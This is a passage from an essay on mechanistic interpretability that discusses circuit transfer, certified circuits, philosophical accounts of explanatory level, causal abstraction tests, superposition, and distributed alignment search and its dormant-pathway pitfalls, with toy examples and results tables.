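| Three names | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

On passive sentences ("John was given a drink by"), the circuit from passive sentences scored 0.52, but the circuit from active sentences that begin "When John and Mary" scored 0.85. On sentences with three names, two other circuits beat the one from those sentences. If circuits described separate mechanisms well, each should outscore the others on the type of sentence it came from.

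Other transfers did worse. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall one of eight boxes, the circuit from questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit.

Some explanations carry over to other inputs, though unevenly. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject–verb agreement that scored 83% on the original template and between 81% and 88% on most altered sentences. It did not carry over to sentences with an adverb added just before the verb's position. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits tracking whether something is alive transferred well when only the sentences or only the type of target changed, but failed in another test.

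Rai and colleagues conclude that the model's computation should determine a circuit's scope, not the researcher's name for the task. They propose grouping examples with similar edge scores, then searching for one circuit per group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, this put at least 87% of the examples into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% expected from random grouping. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialized, one for each variant, compared with two pairs for random groups. For the other pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than random grouping, so the method helps mainly when the model's computation differs greatly between the variants.

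### Editing the set of examples

If a circuit describes a task, replacing one of the example prompts with a similar one should not change the circuit much. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee this by combining the results of many searches. They delete each example with probability p, run the search on the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a unit in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than that share. They also leave out undecided units, which meet neither condition.

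Their guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

For images, Anani and colleagues mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. The search leaves out any given example in 60% of runs, so replacing one example can change the result in at most 40%. A unit with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps at least 55%, which is still a majority. They say that the unit's membership cannot change, but the calculation guarantees only that it keeps a majority. The unit could still fall below 95% and become undecided.

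With larger sets of examples, they report guarantees for up to 59 edits. At the same threshold, this means deleting about 99% of the examples in each run. Hadad and colleagues' guarantees instead concern how one fixed circuit behaves on nearby inputs.

Voting produced smaller circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the voted circuit needed 12.9% of the edges for perfect accuracy, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. On prompts from a different distribution, the figures were 48.7% and 80%, with almost the same accuracy. The guarantee does not cover a change in distribution, so the improvement there is an experimental finding.

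The results for image classifiers look more impressive but are harder to interpret as explanations. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the voted circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model. A circuit for crocodiles was tested only on pictures of crocodiles, so it could score well just by favouring that answer. And since the model misclassifies most of these pictures, a circuit that classifies them correctly does not describe what the model does. Voting also removed neurons that responded to hands and wrists from the circuit for digital watches. If the model uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful explanation should mention them, though Anani and colleagues count their removal as an improvement.

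Voting can also select components that recur but aren't specific to the task. The MLP blocks that dominated every task's circuit in Gemma 2 2B would presumably be selected for all six tasks.

### How much depends on the choice of unit

The trade-off between recurrence and specificity comes partly from the size of the units. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share the block even if they use entirely different neurons. Single neurons may be too small, especially if the model spreads each feature over many of them. Units of intermediate size might both recur and be specific.

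Li and Subramani looked for such units in Gemma-2-2B by repeating their experiments with sparse autoencoder features. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The features were about as specific as neurons. Using them did not remove the trade-off, though the experiments covered only one model and one set of autoencoders.

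Shared components may also be a real property of the model rather than a failure of the method. A head that finds the relevant words in any prompt is useful for many tasks, and Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse could help models generalise. If so, it is wrong to expect every task to have its own components.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace circuits on single prompts by looking for "signals", the parts of a component's output that cause a later head to attend where it does. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in four languages, the models used many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language. Whether the languages share a circuit therefore depends on whether a circuit is defined by its components or by its signals.

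Franco and colleagues found that the circuits for English prompts clustered by the order of the names in GPT-2 small and by the wording in Pythia-160M. They interpret the clusters as different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues object that Franco's group did not test whether a circuit from one cluster would also work on prompts from another.

Circuits that share few units can still have something in common. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) examined neuron circuits in a Qwen model for cyclic sequences, such as weekdays, months and musical notes. The median overlap between two tasks' circuits was only 0.122. Yet interventions with activations from one task could partly repair the model's performance on another, and did so better than control interventions.

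In the IOI task, the pattern of computation can stay the same across prompts while the features that carry it out change. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 learned features that recurred across IOI prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the model still chose the right name every time. When they ablated the top-scoring features for each prompt, which removed many more features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A list of features that explains the choice of "Mary" would therefore be of little use for a sentence about Alice and Tom. The description "the features for whichever name occurs once" would cover both sentences, but it identifies features by their role in the computation rather than their place in the network.

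## Feature-level explanations compared with higher-level ones

One can shorten an explanation by leaving parts out or by describing them more coarsely. A circuit leaves out most of the network's units and keeps the rest exactly as they are. The phrase "the features for whichever name occurs once" instead describes the features more coarsely.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, makes this distinction precise. Two explanations of an event differ horizontally if they cite variables that can vary independently. For example, one explanation of a car crash may cite the wet road and another the driver's anger, and the road can be wet or dry whatever the driver's mood. Explanations differ vertically if they describe the same thing in more or less detail, as when one gives the car's speed as 50 mph and the other as over 30 mph.

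The search for a minimal sufficient set shortens an explanation by removing features, but it does not loosen the conditions on those that remain. The earlier classifier outputs 1 when at least two of a, b and c are 1. When all three are 1, {a, b} is a minimal sufficient set. It drops c but keeps the exact values a = 1 and b = 1, which cover two of the eight possible inputs. The coarser condition "at least two of the features are 1" drops no feature, yet it covers all four inputs for which the output is 1. Exact activation values can also contain a lot of unnecessary detail. If a neuron has the same effect whenever its activation is above 2, an explanation that holds it at 3.7 is too specific, and removing other units will not fix that.

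### Red or scarlet

Philosophers of science have long debated whether coarser causes make better explanations. The standard example is Stephen Yablo's pigeon, which has learned to peck only at red targets and pecks when shown a scarlet one. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo held that "the red colour caused the pigeon to peck" is at least preferable to the same claim about the scarlet colour, and that in this case the first claim is true and the second false.

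His reason is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that nothing less would have produced the effect and nothing more was needed. Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, defines this with the notion of screening off. One possible cause x screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. He also treats a less specific property as "part" of a more specific one, so that being red is part of being scarlet. A cause c is then proportional to an effect if

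1. no part of c screens c off from the effect, and
2. c screens off everything that has c as a part.

Scarlet fails the first condition, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet. Red meets both conditions, because the pigeon would have pecked at a target of any shade of red but not at one of another colour.

The same test applies to the signal that the S-inhibition heads send in GPT-2 small. In Wang and colleagues' patching experiments, changing the position in this signal made the model favour the wrong name, while changing the names had a much smaller effect. "The position of the repeated name" is therefore closer to a proportional cause than "the exact output of these heads", though the names themselves seem to matter a little.

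### Depth as range and depth as abstraction

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, judge an explanation by the what-if questions it lets us answer. In their account, an explanation states the values of some variables and a generalisation, Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), that shows how the outcome depends on them. The explanation is deeper if the generalisation stays true under a wider range of interventions. Galileo's law, h = 4.9t², relates the height of a fall to its duration on Earth. We can't use it to predict a fall on Mars, because the planet is a fixed background condition of the law. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so we can use them to work out how the fall would change if these did.

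An explanation is deeper, in the sense used here, if it shows how the system under study would behave in other conditions, regardless of how many other systems obey the same generalisation. A list of activations from a single prompt is shallow because it doesn't show how the output would change if the names in the prompt were swapped. A circuit with an account of what each head does is deeper.

However, this standard can also favour detailed descriptions over coarse ones. Hitchcock and Woodward expect a theory of a plant's physiology to explain its growth more deeply than a formula based on water and fertiliser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports the objection that, by this measure, the most detailed explanation is always the best. For a neural network, that would be the full set of weights, which determines the result of every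 intervention.

Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, gives a reason to stop earlier. He thinks a good explanation is the least detailed causal story that still guarantees the outcome, or at least makes it very likely. It leaves out details that affect how something happens but not whether it happens. He notes that people call an explanation "deep" both when it reaches down towards physics and when it is strikingly general, and his account tries to accommodate both.

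Strevens's procedure starts with a full causal account from which the outcome follows logically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one then removes any premise the derivation does not need and replaces others with weaker ones that still suffice. To explain why a window broke, one would drop the colour of the rock and replace its exact speed with "fast enough". The first step resembles the search for a minimal sufficient set, and the second is coarsening. In Strevens's terms, a minimal circuit has completed only the first step.

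### How the choice of variables decides the verdict

Franklin-Hall objects that we cannot use proportionality to choose between levels until we have chosen the variables. "Scarlet" is too specific if the alternative is "not scarlet", because some other colours also make the pigeon peck. But if the alternative is "cyan", switching to it always stops the pecking, so each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect. The same is true of "red" and "not red". The two explanations are therefore equally good by Woodward's definition of proportionality, which requires this one-to-one match.

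Activation patching has the same limitation because it typically compares only two values. It can show that a unit matters, but not how broadly to describe the information the unit carries. To determine that, researchers have to test several values that differ in separate respects, as Wang and colleagues did with names and positions.

Requiring the variable to cover every way the effect might come about would rule out scarlet versus cyan, but Franklin-Hall argues that this requirement is too strong. A real pigeon might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. The best explanation would then be that it saw a red target or received food, a tickle or an electric current. This explanation is true and covers more cases than "red" does, but it combines unlike causes and reveals little about any of them. The equivalent for a language model would be "some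 combination of units raised the logit of 'Mary' enough", which is true whenever the model answers "Mary".

The philosopher Tim Räz discusses neural networks in terms of "minimal sufficient statistics", which are easy to confuse with minimal sufficient sets. A statistic is any function of the data. It is sufficient for predicting something if it keeps all the relevant information, and minimal if it is as coarse as possible while doing so. If the pigeon always pecks at red targets and never at others, the minimal sufficient statistic of the target's colour is whether it is red. A minimal sufficient set drops whole features, whereas a minimal sufficient statistic merges values that lead to the same prediction. Because it merges them however different they are, it doesn't on its own prevent disjunctions like the one about food and tickling.

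*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses several ways to rule out explanations that group very different things together. One is to prefer natural properties, which reflect real divisions in the world. Another is Strevens's cohesion requirement, that the processes an explanation groups together must be similar at the level of fundamental physics. By this standard, a rock breaking a bottle and a sonic boom breaking one are too different to share an explanation. Critics reply that good explanations often group very different things. Biologists use the same equations for lions and zebras as for other predators and prey, and don't see this as a defect.

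Woodward's own answer is to use separate variables for causes that work through distinct pathways and can be changed independently. This rule is relatively easy to apply to a network, where researchers can intervene on each pathway, but it can conflict with cohesion. The name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups are separate heads, so the rule would keep them apart. Yet some backups behave much like name movers, so it could be reasonable to group those backups with the name movers and say "some head copies the name".

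### Causal abstraction

Researchers can test whether a coarse description is true of a particular network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out the theory behind such tests in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, for example by fixing the variable at 1, and leaves the other rules in place.

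Let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level one (the algorithm). Two translations connect them: τ turns a state of L into a state of H, and ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. The translations form an exact transformation if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

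The most useful case is a constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of units and a map turns the group's activations into a value of the variable. This can shorten an explanation because several activations may map to the same value and some units may correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

Most tests use interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have on a different input. In a network this is activation patching. The difference is that researchers make the matching change in the algorithm too, and check whether the two outputs agree. Interchange accuracy is the share of such tests in which they do:

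interchange accuracy = (tests in which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all tests).

This is stricter than asking whether a patch has an effect, because the algorithm has to predict what the effect will be.

### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = c, output = h₁ + h₂.

A researcher who sees only inputs, outputs and activations proposes that the network first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and that h₁ carries S. The researcher tests this with the base input (1, 2, 3), whose total is 6, and the source input (4, 5, 9). On the source input, h₁ is 9. Copying this value into the run on the base input gives 9 + 3 = 12. Setting S to 4 + 5 = 9 in the proposed algorithm also gives 12, so the network and the algorithm agree.

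Another researcher proposes that h₁ carries b + c and that the network adds a at the end. This algorithm also gives the right total for every input. After the interchange, however, it predicts 1 + (5 + 9) = 15, but the network outputs 12.

In general, with base input (a, b, c) and source input (a′, b′, c′), the network outputs a′ + b′ + c and the second algorithm predicts a + b′ + c′. They agree only if a′ − a = c′ − c. For random digits, a difference of k has probability (10 − |k|)/100, so the probability that the two differences are equal is

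Σₖ [(10 − |k|)/100]² = 670/10,000 = 6.7%, with k running from −9 to 9.

| What h₁ carries, by hypothesis | Predicted total in the example | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 100% |
| b + c | 15 | 6.7% |
| a alone | 9 | 10% |
| Both a and b, as separate numbers | 12 | 100% |

Like the scarlet target explanation, the hypothesis in the last row is too specific. An h₁ activation of 7 could come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 5. Interchange accuracy doesn't detect this problem, since the prediction depends only on the sum. But the formal definition of constructive abstraction rules the hypothesis out, because no map can recover the original pair of digits from a 7. Proportionality also favours the sum over the pair.

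A score also depends on how many values the output can take. If the network only classified totals as even or odd, the b + c hypothesis would score 50% instead of 6.7%, because its totals would have the right parity half the time. Accuracies for different tasks are therefore hard to compare without knowing what a wrong hypothesis would score.

A second network has three hidden units, g₁ = a, g₂ = b and g₃ = c, which it adds in a single step. The a + b hypothesis scores 100% if S corresponds to g₁ and g₂ together, and the b + c hypothesis scores 100% if S corresponds to g₂ and g₃ together. Méloux and colleagues found that trained networks can also fit more than one such hypothesis. Here both descriptions are correct as long as S only summarizes two units. They conflict if each also claims that the network adds its pair of numbers first, and both claims are false because the network adds all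 three numbers at once.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It makes only changes that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, and checks that the model behaves as before. An interchange intervention, by contrast, usually changes the value of a high-level variable and checks whether the algorithm predicts the new output.

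The hypothesis specifies which parts of the model matter and what information each one carries. The researchers then replace each of these parts with its activation on another input for which it should carry the same information, and every other part with its activation on a random input. They work backwards from the output, so that the inputs to each part also come from suitable examples. If performance drops, the hypothesis has left out something the model uses.

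In the first adding network, under the right hypothesis, the researcher can replace h₁ on the input (3, 4, 1) with its value on (2, 5, 8), because the first two digits add up to 7 in both, and the total stays at 8. Under the b + c hypothesis, the researcher can replace h₁ on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (4, 5, 0), because the last two digits add up to 5 in both. This changes h₁ from 3 to 9 and the total from 6 to 12. For random digits, replacements under the b + c hypothesis leave the total unchanged only about 7.8% of the time.

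Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis, including its claim that the other units are irrelevant. But like interchange accuracy, it doesn't penalise excessive detail. If the hypothesis is that h₁ carries both a and b, the test allows only swaps that preserve both, and these never change the total. At the extreme, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters allows no swaps between different inputs, so it always passes. A good score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis allows many swaps.

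### When an algorithm explains a network

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to explain what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain or a network, to carry out an algorithm. In their main example, a task from psychology, the subject sees two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the subject has to say whether the two pairs share that relation. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

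They describe a handmade network that implements this algorithm. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ encode the first pair. Their outputs are equal only if the objects are the same, so the two neurons together correspond to the variable "the first pair matches". Two more neurons do the same for the second pair. The four neurons in the next layer don't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

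An earlier study found no such groups of neurons in a network that had learned the task by ordinary training. The algorithm did fit after the researchers rotated the space of activations, which made the units weighted combinations of neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some re-description of its variables. It is difficult to decide how much re-description to permit, because with no limit, almost any algorithm for a task will fit.

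They accept this broad definition of implementation but deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. One example is a circuit with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but it matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. By their definition, this circuit can implement the three-step algorithm. But an intervention that makes the first pair count as matching must both set D₁ to 1 and replace the rule for D₂ with one that looks only at the second pair. Someone might well hesitate to say that the circuit succeeds by comparing two relations.

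Geiger and colleagues trace this hesitation to what people want from explanations. For a single system with fixed inputs and outputs, they think it is hard to ask for more than a description of the implementation. But researchers have usually seen only a sample of the system's behaviour and want to predict the rest, including what it will do after further training. They may not even have a precise definition of the task.

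Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If she follows the three-step algorithm, she should also solve it with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, whatever she uses to recognise matching faces does not represent sameness in general. Such predictions work only if the algorithm describes variables that the system itself uses on new inputs. An artificial re-description that fits the old inputs gives no reason to expect this. A 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, cited by Geiger and colleagues, provides some evidence that the approach works for language models. Locating an algorithm's variables helped to predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

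The best explanation may be slightly inaccurate. A network might follow the three-step algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. Strictly speaking, this network implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. But the simpler algorithm lets us say that the network mistakes these two objects for a match, and it may predict more about new cases. Geiger and colleagues leave open when an approximation explains better than a more accurate account. In GPT-2 small, the description "find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other" similarly lets us count the model's wrong answers as errors, but explaining why they occur requires going back to the heads.

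### Which virtues an explanation should have

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanations on the three levels that neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level describes the goal of a process, the algorithmic level describes its steps and representations, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. They say we already know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation level, which consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips. They want explanations that are at the two higher levels but detailed enough to run as a program. An explanation that gives a correct algorithm with no known location in the model would not meet their standard of faithfulness.

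Many explanations might meet that standard to some degree, and their companion paper on explanatory virtues gives criteria for comparing them, drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians judge an explanation by how well it predicts the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Thomas Kuhn's criteria include simplicity, consistency and breadth of scope. David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one can't change its details and still account for the same facts. Philosophers in the nomological tradition value explanations that appeal to general laws.

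These virtues can favour different explanations of the same network. In the adding network, "h₁ carries a + b" is simple and hard to vary, since the other sums fail the interchange test. For the network that adds everything in one step, the same claim is just as simple but easy to vary, because b + c does equally well. A long list of heads may predict one model's behaviour very accurately but have narrow scope. Listing the virtues doesn't settle how to weigh them, so the choice still depends on what the explanation is for.

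### Choosing a level for a purpose

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues think the best division of a network depends on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. On this view, the choice of level is practical, but a description at any level can still be false, as the interchange tests show.

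Editing a model requires knowing which parts of it produce the behavior to be changed. If someone wants GPT-2 small to stop avoiding repeated names, the three-step description identifies the step to change but not the heads that carry it out. The circuit identifies those heads and describes what they do, which indicates what kind of change to make. Even a correct algorithm with a perfect interchange score can leave out information an editor needs. Both adding networks implement "add a and b, then add c". Setting g₂ to 0 in the second network removes b from the total, but no fixed value of h₁ does this in the first, because h₁ already combines a and b.

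The coarser description is usually better for predicting new cases because it identifies what the inputs must have in common. Gao and colleagues expected a model to make mistakes on long lists because they thought it averaged over opening brackets, and this prediction didn't depend on which units did the averaging. Coarse descriptions are worse at predicting exceptions. The three steps for IOI imply that GPT-2 small will always choose the name that occurs once, so they can't be used to predict which sentences it will get wrong.

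Two models are hardest to compare when each is explained by a list of units. The third head in the ninth layer of one model has no particular relation to the head in the same position in another model, which may not even have nine layers. Algorithms are easier to compare, because researchers can look for the same high-level variables in both models and run the same interchange tests. They would have to do this to find out whether Gemma-3-4B follows the same three steps as GPT-2 small. Gemma's lack of a single decisive head does not rule this out, because several heads could carry out a step together.

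## Where no single unit stands for one thing

An explanation that lists neurons or attention heads is easiest to use when each one serves one function. A representation is local if every feature has its own unit, and distributed if each feature involves many units and each unit takes part in many features. Paul Smolensky described distributed features in 1986 as patterns, meaning weighted combinations of neurons (recounted in Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*).

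Superposition is a stronger condition than distributed representation. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. A representation can be distributed without superposition. For example, two neurons can store two features along perpendicular directions that are tilted relative to the neurons. Rotating the axes then gives each feature its own axis, but no rotation can do this for three features in two neurons.

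### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

When a feature is present, the network adds its vector to the activations. Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of its vector with the activations. The dot product of any two different feature vectors is −1/2 (for example, f₂ · f₃ = 1/4 − 3/4). If only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −1/2. A later layer that sets negative numbers to zero can recover the feature perfectly.

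This only works while features are rare. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the reading for each is 1/2, and if all three are present, their vectors cancel and every reading is 0. Directions can overlap less in large networks, which have more dimensions. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.04, so the stream could hold many more than 768 features if few of them occur together.

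Here is what happens to the readings when someone removes the first neuron:

| Feature present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings with neuron 1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, −0.75, 0.75 |

The ablation eliminates feature 1 and lowers the readings of the other two features from 1 to 0.75. If each feature had its own neuron, removing one neuron would affect only that neuron's feature.

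Suppose the network outputs the name of the feature with the highest reading, and feature 2 is present. With neuron 1 set to 0, neuron 2 still produces the right answer, so {neuron 2} is a minimal sufficient set. But {neuron 2} is also the minimal sufficient set when feature 3 is present. The same set explains two different answers, and only neuron 2's value distinguishes them.

The minimal sufficient set depends on the ablation. If neuron 1 takes its value from an input with feature 1, the activations become (1, 0.87). The readout is then 1 for feature 1 and only 0.25 for feature 2, so the network gives the wrong answer and {neuron 2} is no longer sufficient. Neuron 1 is not sufficient either, because it has the same value for features 2 and 3. The minimal sufficient set is now both neurons, the whole layer.

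An explanation that cites directions is shorter, since "the reading of feature 2 is 1" identifies the feature in one item. But the readings along overlapping directions can't vary independently. The three vectors sum to zero, so the three readings do too, and raising the reading of feature 1 by 1 along f₁ lowers the other two by 1/2 each.

### The argument that nothing in particular caused the output

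In 1990, Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some distributed networks contain nothing one could single out as the cause of an output. (Connectionism is the view that the mind works like a neural network.) Their target was folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining actions by beliefs and desires. The argument goes as follows:

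1. Folk psychology treats beliefs as discrete states that have a content and that cause actions and other beliefs. If Alice has two beliefs that would each give her a reason to go to the office, it makes sense to say that she went because of one and not the other.
2. Some networks store many propositions in one set of connection weights. Each proposition involves many weights, each weight helps to store many propositions, and the hidden units have no meaning of their own.
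3. The network uses all these weights together to produce any answer, so it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition caused the answer and another did not.
4. Such a network therefore contains no discrete states of the kind that folk psychology requires.
5. If human memory works like such a network, there are no beliefs as folk psychology conceives of them.

The conclusion is conditional. In a later exchange with the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich described its scope as "certain sorts of connectionist models of belief or propositional memory". The second and third steps bear on how to explain a neural network, but the fifth does not. If those two steps hold for a language model, the model cannot have answered "Paris" because of one stored fact about the Eiffel Tower.

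Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied in 1994 with a counterexample to the third step. They took the argument to assume that when the connections that store one proposition are active, everything else stored in those connections is active too. A network even simpler than theirs can show why this doesn't follow. It has two inputs, and its output is the sum of each input times its weight. It should output 2 for cue A, which is (1, 1), and 4 for cue B, which is (1, −1). Storing the first fact adds (1, 1) to the weights and storing the second adds (2, −2), so the weights are (3, −1). The output is then 3 − 1 = 2 for A and 3 + 1 = 4 for B.

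Both weights help store both facts, and the network uses both weights to answer either cue. Subtracting the second fact leaves the weights at (1, 1), and the network then still outputs 2 for cue A but outputs 0 for cue B. The answer to cue A therefore comes only from the first fact, even though neither fact has a weight to itself.

The facts separate this cleanly only because the cues are perpendicular. If the cues were unit vectors 120 degrees apart, the second fact would add −1/2 times its own answer to the response to cue A, so responsibility would be a matter of degree. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance what to subtract.

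Clark replied that discrete states may exist at a higher level of description. Even if no hidden unit has a meaning, the patterns of activation across all the units may fall into meaningful groups, which cluster analysis can find. This addresses the second step better than the third, because a cluster, like a probe, can't show that the network uses the information. Testing that requires changing the pattern and seeing what happens to the output.

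### Searching for a direction to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, does this. It extends interchange interventions from whole units to directions.

Their running example is a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden units are

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8. To test whether H₁ carries x₁, one can run the network on (0, 1) and copy in the value of H₁ from (1, 1). The output should become "true", but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The network has simply rotated its inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden activations back gives two new coordinates, one equal to x₁ and the other to x₂. Swapping the first of these changes the output as predicted.

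When the right rotation is unknown, DAS learns it:

1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, and choose a layer and a number of dimensions k.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply the layer's activations by a rotation matrix R.
3. Copy k of the rotated coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Make the matching swap in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.
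5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that they agree more often, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

For a single direction v of length 1, the swap changes the base activations h to

h + (v · h′ − v · h) v,

where h′ is the source activations. The choice of k is a weakness, because researchers have to find it by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, which learns how many dimensions to swap.

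Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on the task from the previous section, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects share the same relation. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found directions for both "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an interchange accuracy of 1.00 on the training pairs. A search through groups of neurons reached at most 0.60, and the neurons closest to the learned directions scored 0.73. In the third layer, DAS scored roughly 0.5, about the same as guessing.

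They also checked whether a variable was really a combination of simpler ones. In this network, they could not recover the first object's identity from the directions for "the first pair matches", so the network seems to represent the relation itself. In a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace with a perfect interchange score for "this word entails that one", as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second search split the subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. The layer stored the two words separately, and the perfect score had made it seem to represent the relation between them.

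### Dormant pathways

Swapping the activation along a direction between two inputs can change the output even if the direction plays no part in the model's ordinary computation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how. The swap works only if the activation along the direction differs between the two inputs and changing it affects the output. A direction can meet these conditions by combining two unrelated parts. One is disconnected, meaning it varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs.

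Their toy network copies a number x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Here h₁ equals x but doesn't affect the output, h₂ is always 0, and h₃ carries x to the output. Suppose x is 1, and someone swaps in the activations for an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if h₃ had changed to 5. But h₃ is still 1. The swap changed the output by giving h₂ a value it never has on any input.

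To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 small, at a point between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They searched the residual stream and the neurons of a nearby MLP block that Wang and colleagues had found to have no significant role in the IOI task. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction. In the MLP block, this is the part that the output matrix maps to zero, and in the residual stream, it is the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries.

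| What the patch replaces | Fall in the logit difference | Share of prompts where the model switches to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP block's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
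| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing all the block's neurons slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part. It is also close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78), and the S-inhibition heads write to it. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept only the residual-stream direction as faithful.

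Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) expect dormant pathways to be common, because an MLP block's output matrix maps many directions to zero. In GPT-2 small, the matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later layers. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

This may also explain why edits to a model's facts succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as earlier work found. Such an edit makes a small change to the weights of one MLP block, which can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits are approximately equivalent to intervening on one direction, and that the intervention has almost no effect without the direction's disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of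 where the fact was stored.

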